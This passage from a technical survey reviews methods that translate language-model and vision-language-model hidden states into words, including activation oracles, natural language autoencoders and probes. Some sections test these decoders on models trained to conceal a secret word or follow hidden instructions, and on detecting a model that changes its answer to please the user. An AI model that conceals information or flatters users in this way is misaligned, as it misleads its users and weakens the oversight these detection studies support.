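The evaluation also did not test whether the model uses what the readout describes. Krojer and colleagues tried deleting either the more or the less interpretable visual tokens, as judged by cosine similarity, to see which mattered more for captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. A fitting phrase from LatentLens is therefore evidence that a visual token resembles certain text, but the token's effect on the model's answer remains unknown.

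## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A trained decoder is a language model that receives another model's hidden states as part of its prompt and has learned from many examples to write about them. Unlike LatentLens, it can answer questions and isn't limited to stored phrases. Nearly all of the research uses hidden states from text, though one small independent project has trained a decoder on photographs.

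### LatentQA

Patchscopes also has a language model describe a copied vector, but that model was not trained to take hidden states as input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a model to do so by adapting LLaVA's training method, replacing the image vectors with hidden states.

The training examples need hidden states whose meaning the researchers already know. To get them, Pan and colleagues gave a target model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an unrelated question about the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers for each example, such as a question about how the assistant will speak, with the answer that it will speak like a pirate. The full set has 16,732 items about goals, personas and facts in the prompt.

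The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The hidden states $H$ come from layer 15 of the target and enter the decoder at layer 0, in front of the question $q$. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{decoder}}(a_t \mid a_{<t}, H, q)$$

where $a$ is the known answer.

If $H$ includes the hidden state of the word "pirate", the decoder may learn only to copy that word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore gave the decoder only the hidden states from the question about the sky, which still contain some information about the instruction because of attention. In early experiments without such precautions, the decoder often failed on new kinds of input.

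In the main test, the target model impersonated one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the training data. The decoder received only the hidden states of the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was still 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and 77.3 points higher than that of SelfIE, the untrained method. On an easier list that mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, its lead over GPT-4 shrank to 2.7 points, presumably because the conversation itself revealed more.

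### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle questions unlike any in its training. A prompt for one of their oracles looks like this:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

Each question mark is a placeholder for one vector. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the vector $v_i$ to the placeholder's own hidden state $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

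$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The original length of $v_i$ drops out of this formula, which removes one of the obstacles to patching image vectors.

The training data has about a million examples of three kinds. The first is LatentQA's questions, and the second is yes/no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives 1 to 20 consecutive hidden states and predicts up to 20 word pieces that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples of this third kind without labelling. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours.

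Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In the Taboo game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle was trained only on hidden states from the ordinary version of the model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads hidden states. On models that follow a concealed instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model, on three of four such tasks. More varied training data improved results in most cases.

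### Text inversion

Oracles train mostly by predicting the words around a hidden state, so they can answer a question by recovering the nearby text and working from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this shortcut text inversion. Suppose a hidden state comes from the end of "The film was a waste of two hours", and the oracle answers that the model classifies the review as negative. The oracle may have read the model's classification from the hidden state, or it may have recovered the sentence and inferred the sentiment independently, as any reader could.

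An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can answer some questions from general knowledge rather than from the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already raised a similar doubt about earlier methods, because a model can do well on their benchmarks without access to the hidden states.

On three tasks where the nearby text doesn't help, the released oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or near chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. It couldn't reliably detect whether the model had changed an answer to please the user, or identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle. Its answers to other questions were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, it confidently invented details.

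Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that part of this poor performance comes from the scoring. On a similar task about pleasing the user, the original oracle tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so its accuracy was 50%. But this default answer hid information the oracle had picked up. It usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83.

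Bauer and colleagues also rewrote the training questions to make text inversion less useful. Another language model split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two, then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its hidden states. On their test suite, where 0 is chance, replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Training on text that the target model had written, supplying five neighbouring layers at once, and adding the vectors at greater strength together raised it to 0.435. The new oracle's answers were less vague, but it still often made things up.

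Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree helps filter out invented ones. In one version of the Taboo game, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

### Concepts an oracle learns to leave out

An oracle that trains on the hidden states of one particular model might be expected to become an expert on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that it can become worse. They trained oracles on models that play Taboo with a fixed secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then asked for the word. For models that give helpful hints, the results were:

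| Oracle's training | Names the secret word |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with no secret | 94% |
| Taboo model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Taboo model with the same secret word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still find the word in the last oracle's hidden states, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answers. Every oracle did worse on models that refuse to discuss their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

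A plausible reason is that the secret word was present in every training example but never part of the correct answer, so training rewarded the oracle for ignoring it. If so, the oracle could also learn to ignore any other property that is always present in the hidden states but never in the training answers.

### Rebuilding the hidden state from its description

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from answers that someone already knows. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, learn from the hidden states themselves. One model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state $h$ into a text $z$. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the error of the round trip:

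$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Both begin as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$ and ends with a learned matrix and offset. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

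which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average hidden state $\bar h$ and 1 if it makes no errors.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because it produces words, which can't be adjusted in small steps. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the descriptions that give the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

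This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, which included a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two models weren't relying much on a private code.

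The descriptions have helped explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, descriptions of the activations at a line break in a poem mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit", and steering the model with an edited description changed the rhyme about half the time.

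Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims.

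The autoencoders for open models also tend to describe the surface of the text. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines 40,000 descriptions from Gemma 3 12B, most of which identify the kind of document, quote some nearby words and then discuss the current word. The part about the current word contributed most to the reconstruction. These descriptions resemble text inversion, since quoting the input is an easy way to identify the hidden state it produced.

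Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that descriptions can do more than repeat the text. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language from the descriptions than from the original text. They improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of earlier positions. A short final phase of training, in which a judge model rewarded true claims, made the descriptions more accurate, but using that reward for longer made them vague.

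They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better descriptions. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention the method behind a mathematical answer or to reveal a book's period, even though the reconstruction error kept falling.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training criterion allows a description to be wrong about what a hidden state does. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the state, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. For example, if a hidden state is described as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, the state may represent that suspicion or only the artificial style of the prompt. The reconstructor could succeed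 in either case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases by other means, so the objection applies most strongly to unchecked descriptions.

The verbalizer responds fairly systematically to a vector's content. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave it combinations such as king − man + woman that were not in its training data. Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word (here "queen") when the vectors came from the words' own positions. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

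### One decoder for several models

The decoders described so far read hidden states from the model they were initialized from, or from a closely related one. The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) lets one decoder read hidden states from several models. For each model and layer, a trained adapter converts a hidden state into a short series of vectors that the decoder accepts as input. The adapter does the same job as the connector in a vision-language model, and the researchers tried two designs taken from such connectors.

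Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text up to the hidden state's position. In the second, the adapter and some added decoder weights learn to answer questions about that text. The table shows how much a decoder's score drops when it reads another model's hidden states. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

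| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (reads itself) | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-4B (reads another model) | 0.289 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.274 |

The overall loss is about 4%, and it comes from questions about specific facts, where the score falls by 10%. Some of the loss may be because the second decoder has half as many parameters. Using adapters also means that adding a model takes less training. The researchers froze a Qwen3-4B decoder that had been trained on Llama's hidden states, then trained only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B's own hidden states. This decoder scored 0.260, compared with 0.254 for a decoder fully trained on those hidden states, 0.235 for LatentQA and 0.198 for an activation oracle.

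The first stage is text inversion by design, so a good score shows that a hidden state preserves the text. The researchers therefore present the output as a readout of recoverable information and make no claim about how the model works.

### Decoders tried on images

*SRT Verbalizer v1*, an independent release, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads hidden states from much larger vision-language models and writes captions. It works from one stored record for each photograph, taken from layer 52 of Qwen3.8-27B or layer 47 of gemma-4-31B. The test uses each caption to search for the right photograph among 123,287. The results for Qwen3.8-27B were:

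| Source of the caption | Right photograph ranked first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own record | 12.3% | 20 |
| A person | 10.1% | 39 |
| Another photograph's record | 0% | 63,541 |
| The average record | 0% | 59,911 |

A random search would give a median rank of about 61,644. The last two rows show that the captions depend on the record. Given the average record, the decoder always wrote the same sentence about a man standing on a bench, so a caption like that would be weak evidence about any particular picture.

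The decoder's lead over human captions is less impressive than it looks, because people who caption a photograph aren't trying to distinguish it from 123,286 others, and the decoder may have learned wording that suits the search system. The decoder also captions whole photographs and doesn't answer questions about a patch.

A related release, the *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer*, was trained on text and is meant to read image states as well. But for images, its documentation recommends searching a collection of existing captions, much as LatentLens does. For a small picture of a horse, the search returned a caption about an old black and white photo of someone riding a horse. The horse is correct, but the other details describe the photograph the caption was written for.

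Other projects study related vectors but don't provide a readout of visual tokens. *LaME* (2026) trains a small decoder to recover answers from vectors that a model computes from images, videos and documents, but only to improve those vectors during training. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) examines the extra vectors that a model called Monet generates while reasoning about a picture, and finds that they hold little visual information. These vectors are part of Monet's reasoning and don't represent image patches.

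Nobody appears to have published a decoder that answers open questions about the visual tokens of individual patches, so we can only infer what such a decoder would need, mostly from the experiments on text.

### What a decoder for visual tokens would need

The training data would have to include visual tokens. Scaling corrects their length, but a decoder trained only on text has not been exposed to the large component that image vectors share. Subtracting the average visual token might help, since verbalizers seem to work on differences between vectors, and so might a simple learned map. In the *SRT-Sunstone Linear Head*, a pair of matrices raised the rate at which a photograph's hidden state retrieved one of its own captions from 28.8% to 66.1%, and a more complex network did no better. But that result is for whole photographs rather than patches.

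A first experiment wouldn't need new training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for Gemma 3 12B and 27B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how these Gemma models also accept images, representing each as 256 visual tokens. A researcher could pass those tokens to the released verbalizer. If the reconstruction were poor, the description might still be good, because the reconstructor has only learned to produce text vectors. Refitting the reconstructor's final matrix and offset on visual tokens would take little compute and help check whether this was the problem.

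As a training label, a caption such as "a dog on a sofa" leaves out most of what a decoder might report. For a study of neurons in monkeys, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe each image in enough detail for someone to recreate it. An image generator then drew a picture from the description, and the researchers compared it with the original. The same check could filter out poor labels for a decoder, but it wouldn't show which image patch holds which detail. Computer-generated scenes would, because the program that draws them specifies the colour, material and position of everything in view.

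The labels should also cover a variety of topics. Every photograph has lighting and most have shadows, but captions rarely mention either. A decoder trained on captions might learn to ignore lighting and shadows, as the Taboo oracles seem to have learned to ignore "leaf". The opposite mistake is to ask for details that the visual tokens don't contain, such as the text on a distant number plate. Bauer and colleagues suspect that such unanswerable questions teach an oracle to guess. One safeguard would be to keep only questions that the vision-language model can answer from the image.

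**Many vectors per question.** The oracle's word-prediction examples contain at most 20 vectors, but a question about a dog in an image may involve a hundred, one for each of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens that the dog covers. On text, giving the oracle more vectors helps. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to backtrack, and its score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 hidden states instead of only the last one.

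A row of placeholders also doesn't show how the patches are arranged in the image. A patch and the one below it are 10 placeholders apart in a region 10 patches wide, but 6 apart in a region 6 patches wide. The visual tokens may carry some information about position, but putting each patch's row and column in the prompt would be safer.

Averaging the vectors would reduce computation but lose small details. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging over more positions made a secret word harder to recover, because the word appeared mainly at a few of them. Averaging over more positions also made fabricated information easier to detect, up to a point, because the signs of fabrication were spread across a long passage. By the same logic, an average over 64 image patches would preserve information about sky that fills them all, but a number plate that covers two of them would contribute only about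 3% of the average.

An autoencoder for visual tokens could score highly with descriptions that contain little detail. Suppose that the kind of object accounts for 80% of the variance in visual tokens, colour and texture for 15%, and the exact arrangement of parts for 5%. A description that let the reconstructor recover only the kind of object would score 0.80. Describing the complete arrangement as well would add only 0.05, so training would reward the verbalizer little for including it.

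Rescaling the directions so that each has the same variance would give small details more weight, but would also reward the verbalizer for describing noise. Training could instead require the rebuilt vector to be closer to the right visual token than to tokens from nearly identical pictures, such as the same dog with a different collar, so that the description would have to mention the collar. The target could also be the picture itself, and the *Vision-Language-Vision Auto-Encoder* (2025) uses a pretrained image generator for a related purpose. But a picture contains details that the hidden state may have lost, so this target could reward the verbalizer for inventing them.

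### Answering from a recovered caption

Text inversion likely has a counterpart in images. A decoder could recover "a dog on a sofa" from the visual tokens and then answer every question from that sentence. If asked the sofa's colour, it might say "brown" because many sofas are brown, and it would often be right. Given a single patch, the decoder might recover the scene and describe things outside the patch. For example, it could mention sand when given a patch of sky from a beach photograph.

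Recovering a caption is still more useful than recovering nearby text, which the user already has. A recovered caption shows that the visual tokens contain at least that much information about the picture. But when an answer goes beyond the caption, the user can't tell whether the extra detail comes from the visual tokens or from general knowledge.

The controls in *SRT Verbalizer v1* wouldn't detect a decoder that recovers a caption from the hidden states and answers from that caption. If a researcher supplies another photograph's hidden states, the recovered caption changes and so do the answers. Critics of activation oracles recommend leaving the vectors out, which would expose a decoder that relies only on general knowledge, but not one that relies on a caption.

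A better control is to give a text-only model the caption $c$ and the same questions, and then measure the decoder's advantage:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Accuracy}(\text{decoder} \mid H, q) - \mathrm{Accuracy}(\text{text model} \mid c, q)$$

The questions have to be about details the caption omits. Otherwise, the gain will be near zero even for a decoder that reads the visual tokens well.

Pairs of pictures would make the test stricter. Two photographs could share the caption "a dog on a sofa", with the dog facing left in one and right in the other. Asked which way the dog faces, a decoder that works only from the caption would give the same answer for both, so it would get half of the answers right but never both in a pair. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. A decoder that does much better than that must be using visual detail that the caption leaves out.

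## Visual information that single tokens and words miss

Even a perfect translation of image vectors into words would leave two problems. First, a readout usually assumes that each visual token represents one image patch, but many tokens contain almost no information about the image, and some contain information from other parts of it. Second, some visual details, such as the exact curve of a handle, have no short name.

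### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Fan and colleagues looked for repetition among the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B just before they enter the language model. They picked a token $a$ and grouped it with every token pointing in nearly the same direction:

$$C_a = \{\, j : \cos(p_a, p_j) \ge 0.9 \,\}$$

They did this for 10,000 photographs and compared each cluster's average across photographs. Some averages barely changed whatever the photograph showed, so the tokens in those clusters can't give the model much information about a particular image.

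Sink tokens are named after attention sinks, positions that attract attention despite containing little information. Some stand out in CLIP, where their vectors are longer than 75. Others become sinks in the language model's second layer, where one of two particular numbers in their vectors grows to at least 20 times the vector's typical value. Dead tokens, the uninformative 30% mentioned earlier, form the largest cluster. They resemble no word and receive little attention. Fan and colleagues describe the remaining tokens, about 60%, as alive.

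To test whether the model needs each group, they removed it at the input:

| Tokens removed | All tests | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens, at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

Nearly all the benefit of removing dead tokens came from tests of locating objects.

The embedding readout returns "igh" for the average of the CLIP sinks and "jav" for the average of the others, so a fragment that keeps appearing on unrelated photographs may come from a sink. But Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that sorting individual tokens by their nearest word is unreliable. It misclassified many of the language model's sinks as alive. Comparing each token with the average of every group, including the alive one, worked better.

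Kim and colleagues also found that dead tokens can matter as a group. They tested three methods that speed up a model by discarding half its visual tokens. Exempting dead tokens from removal raised scores by 0.93% on average with one method, DivPrune, and made almost no difference with the other two. Each dead token receives little attention, but together they receive about as much as the alive tokens, so removing many of them may change how the remaining tokens interact. Kim and colleagues don't take this as evidence that dead tokens contain visual information.

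The 60% figure applies to LLaVA-1.5 and shouldn't be generalised. Fan and colleagues report in their supplement that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL have no such repetitive clusters. They suspect CLIP is the source of the repetition in LLaVA.

### What an alive token contains at the input

To test how much a single alive token can hold, Fan and colleagues made 70 images, each with an object or a few characters small enough to fit in one patch. They asked LLaVA what was there, what colour it was and how many there were. The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and number right. It could read "Jack" but often failed on strings such as "gb" that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

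They conclude that alive tokens hold several facts before the language model begins processing. However, the test doesn't quite isolate one token, because CLIP's attention can copy information about the object into the tokens around it. In one of their examples, the answer came from outside the patch. LLaVA correctly described a small "9" as green, although the embedding readout at its token gave only words such as "nine" and "integer". The model still answered green when they recoloured the digit blue, but its answer changed with the colour of the background. Omitting "green" from the readout was therefore correct, but someone who read only that token would have missed the information the model used to answer.

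### Register tokens

Some tokens may describe the whole image. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported that large vision encoders use a few uninformative background patches as storage. The tokens at these patches have unusually long vectors, lose much of the detail of their own patch and take on information about the whole image. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, gives the encoder another place to store this information. Researchers also call the background tokens that play this role "register tokens". Their positions needn't have anything to do with the content they store, so they are another possible reason why decoding a patch can produce words that don't describe it.

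Fan and colleagues dispute this account for CLIP. They averaged the long-vector tokens within each of 1,000 photographs and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between the averages. Removing these tokens also did no harm, so they consider the tokens redundant placeholders. Neither result rules out that the tokens store some information about each image. If the part common to all images had length 75 and the part specific to each image had length 5, the cosine similarity would be 0.996 even if the specific parts were at right angles to each other. Removing the tokens would also do no harm if other tokens held the same information.

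### Training tokens to describe their own patches

Ordinary training gives visual tokens no direct signal at the last layer, which is the likely reason the tuned lens failed on them. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* adds a term called the Logit Lens Loss, which acts on these tokens directly. For a word $v$, such as "cat", and the set $B$ of visual tokens inside a box drawn around the cat,

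$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_L(v\mid i)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\bar B|}\sum_{i\notin B}\log\big(1-p_L(v\mid i)\big)$$

Here $p_L$ is the logit lens probability at the last layer and $\bar B$ contains the tokens outside the box. The first sum rewards "cat" inside the box and the second penalises it elsewhere. Training minimises the usual loss plus half of this term. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

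| Measure | Original model | Usual fine-tuning | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object (RefCOCO) | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| The same, longer descriptions (RefCOCOg) | 53.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| Yes/no questions about objects (POPE) | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| Median error in pointing at an object | 7.07 pixels | 6.95 pixels | 6.30 pixels |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

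The outlines come from thresholding a map of the word's probability at each patch, so better outlines are direct evidence of better readouts. The model's own answers improved less, except on POPE, for which the researchers trained it separately. The method requires boxes around objects, as well as fine-tuning, which the researchers ran on four A100 GPUs. It still works less well when many instances of the same object fill the picture.

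The labels are also coarser than the patches. For the description "a woman in a blue shirt", the method trains the tokens in the woman's box towards "woman", "blue" and "shirt", so even a token for a patch of her face is trained towards "shirt". The probabilities at one token must sum to one, so the three words can't all have probabilities above a third. A word in the readout indicates that the patch lies in the box of something whose description includes that word, but the patch itself may not show it. As with VISTA, a good readout describes the retrained model rather than the original.

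### Two similar cups

Suppose a photograph shows two white cups side by side, and the left cup's handle is slightly more curved. In a made-up three-dimensional space, the visual token for the left handle is (3, 1, 0.2) and the one for the right handle is (3, 1, −0.2). The output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "cup", (0, 1, 0) for "white" and (0, 0.2, 1) for "ferry".

| Token | cup | white | ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
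| Left handle | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Right handle | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both tokens have "cup" and "white" as their top two words. The difference in curvature affects only the score of "ferry", which has no obvious connection to handles. So the unembedding matrix doesn't necessarily destroy the information. It turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, one for each word piece in the vocabulary, and the complete list of scores would normally determine the vector's direction. The information is lost when readers keep only the top few words and expect them to make sense.

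A researcher who lists the top words for every token of the photograph would keep some facts and lose others:

| Fact | In the list of words for each token |
|---|---|
| The cups are white | Kept |
| Roughly where they are | Kept, because the researcher knows each token's position |
| There are two of them | Kept if a gap separates the tokens that read "cup", but lost if the cups overlap |
| One is 5 pixels taller | Usually lost, because a patch is 14 pixels high |
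| One handle is more curved | Lost, because both read "cup" and "white" |
| Both have the same glaze | Lost, unless the glaze has a name such as "speckled" |
| The left cup stands in front | Lost, because the relation belongs to neither cup alone |

The visual tokens themselves also contain positions, in a form that words express poorly. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) treats a visual token as a sum of content and position,

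$$x_p = s_p + P\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p$$

where $s_p$ is the content of patch $p$, $\psi(p)$ encodes its row and column, $P$ is a matrix and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small remainder. The model can answer "left" or "right" if the difference between those two words' output vectors lines up with the horizontal part of $P\psi(p)$. But that part can vary from column to column, and English has no everyday word for column 14 of 24.

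### What probes recover

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from hidden states. It can use any direction in those states, including directions that match no word. Comparing a probe with a word readout on the same visual tokens therefore indicates how much the readout misses.

Veikherman and colleagues made this comparison for properties that do have names. They trained linear classifiers on an object's visual tokens and compared them with internal confidence and with their own method, which ranks the candidate words. The AUROC scores for LLaVA-1.6-7B were:

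| Method | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Linear classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Ranks of candidate words | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranking the words also matched or slightly beat the classifier. So when the candidates have names, the vocabulary can be as informative as a probe, provided the method uses more than the top-ranked words. Ranking couldn't reveal the curve of the handle, though, because no candidate word describes it.

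For things without names, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, compared hidden states with the model's answers. The model saw a marked point, shape or face in one picture and had to choose its match from four options in another. Instead of training a probe, they measured how similar the visual tokens $A$ of the marked item were to the tokens $B$ of each option,

$$S(A,B) = \sum_{i\in A}\max_{j\in B}\cos(h_i, h_j)$$

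and picked the highest score. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the better of two ways of prompting and the best layer for the hidden states. Guessing would score 25%.

| Item to match | Model's answer | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Part with a name, such as a pedal | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Part without a name | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shape | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented squiggle | 57.1% | 86.1% |
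| Celebrity's face | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown face | 65.7% | 74.1% |

Names make a large difference for parts and shapes but not for faces, where the gap between answers and hidden states is about the same for both kinds. Asking this model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because it generated made-up descriptions and then based its answers on them. The logit lens can be just as misleading. In Gemma 3 12B, it decoded a token from a star as "triangle", "pointed" and finally "star" in successive late layers, and a token from a squiggle as "legs".

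Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% when the names were random strings and to 86.0% when they were ordinary words such as "anchor". Training it directly to match squiggles raised accuracy to 98.7% on new squiggles and also helped it match mazes it had never seen. Yet the logit lens gave fewer distinct words for different squiggles after this training than after training with ordinary words as names. A model can thus learn to use visual detail that doesn't appear among the logit lens's top words.

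Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialProbe*, trained linear probes on 18 models, using computer-generated scenes of objects on a table. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100:

| Property | Probes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 84–94 | 51 |
| Direction an object faces | 49–58 | 15 |
| Whether two block shapes fit together | 4–20 | 0 |

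The ranges cover four stages, from the connector's output to the position where the answer begins. On questions about which of two cubes was above the other, the models were right 90.0% of the time when the upper cube also appeared higher in the image, but 34.8% when it didn't. The probes were still 81–96% accurate in the second case, so the hidden states contained the spatial relation even though the models often answered incorrectly.

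The probes also did badly on block shapes, so the poor result there can't be attributed to the use of words. But Yang and colleagues averaged an object's visual tokens before applying a probe, which loses the arrangement of the object's parts.

### Reading several tokens together

Results on a counting task provide evidence that reading tokens together can recover more information than averaging them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two sides, and asks for the exact number of blocks of each colour. Qwen3.5-27B gave a completely correct answer for 3.0% of the objects. A probe that learned which of the connector's output vectors to attend to got 65.0% right. Probes on averaged features from a range of vision encoders got at most 3.5% right. Training data may explain part of the difference, because the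 attention probe trained on 800 other objects, while the probes on averaged features had only the 100 test objects, split into folds for training and testing.

The attention probe may also do some of the counting itself. Its score shows that the counts can be computed from the visual tokens, but there may be no single token that represents "three red blocks". The language model can learn to compute the counts too. Fine-tuning it on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and connector frozen, raised its accuracy to 68.6%.

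A decoder asked how the two cups differ would likewise need all the tokens that cover both. Names longer than one word piece are a separate problem, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses for text. Their method takes a first piece such as "black" from a word-piece readout, has the model complete it to a phrase such as "black hole", and checks whether the phrase's vector matches the hidden state. On 2,400 prompts, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time when the first piece came from the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. They didn't test the method on images, and a phrase still helps only with things that have names.

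### Heat maps and pictures as readouts

Heat maps like those of Jiang and colleagues show the probability of one chosen word at every patch. A heat map for "cup" would show the rough outline of both cups, their spacing and their relative size, none of which the word expresses. Such maps can work well when the model is trained with the Logit Lens Loss. Passing the maps from this training to a separate segmentation model raised Qwen's RefCOCO score from 71.2 to 80.1, but the sharper edges come from the segmentation model, so they aren't evidence of what the visual tokens contain.

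A heat map also requires the researcher to know what to look for, and it can be blurry even when the word is right, as the verbalization lens's poor overlap scores show. For the curved handle, the researcher could use a visual token instead of the word. Colouring every patch by its similarity to the left handle's token might show that the right handle is a weaker match, but it wouldn't show why.

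A picture could show the curve without naming it. Wybitul and colleagues searched for pictures that match a word's vector, and the same kind of search could start from a visual token $h$ instead:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I\; \cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)}(I) - \mu,\; h - \mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average visual token. This remains a proposal. Many different pictures could produce nearly the same token, so a single result might include a curve that the token doesn't specify. Running the search from several random starting images would help. Details that change from one result to the next can't be ones the token determines, while a curve that appears in all of them probably is, unless the search itself favours curves.

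## Testing whether a description reports what the model uses

Suppose a method returns "lamp" for a visual token, and the photograph does contain a lamp. That is weak evidence about the model. The method may return "lamp" for most living rooms, or the decoder may have guessed. The hidden state may also contain the information without the model using it to answer. Each possibility needs its own control:

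| Question | Control | Result that counts against the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Does the readout match the image? | Score it against other images | It fits them nearly as well |
| Did it come from the hidden state? | Give the decoder no activation, or one from another image | The description hardly changes |
| Does the model use the information? | Change the hidden state and let the model answer (a causal test) | The answer doesn't change as the readout predicts |

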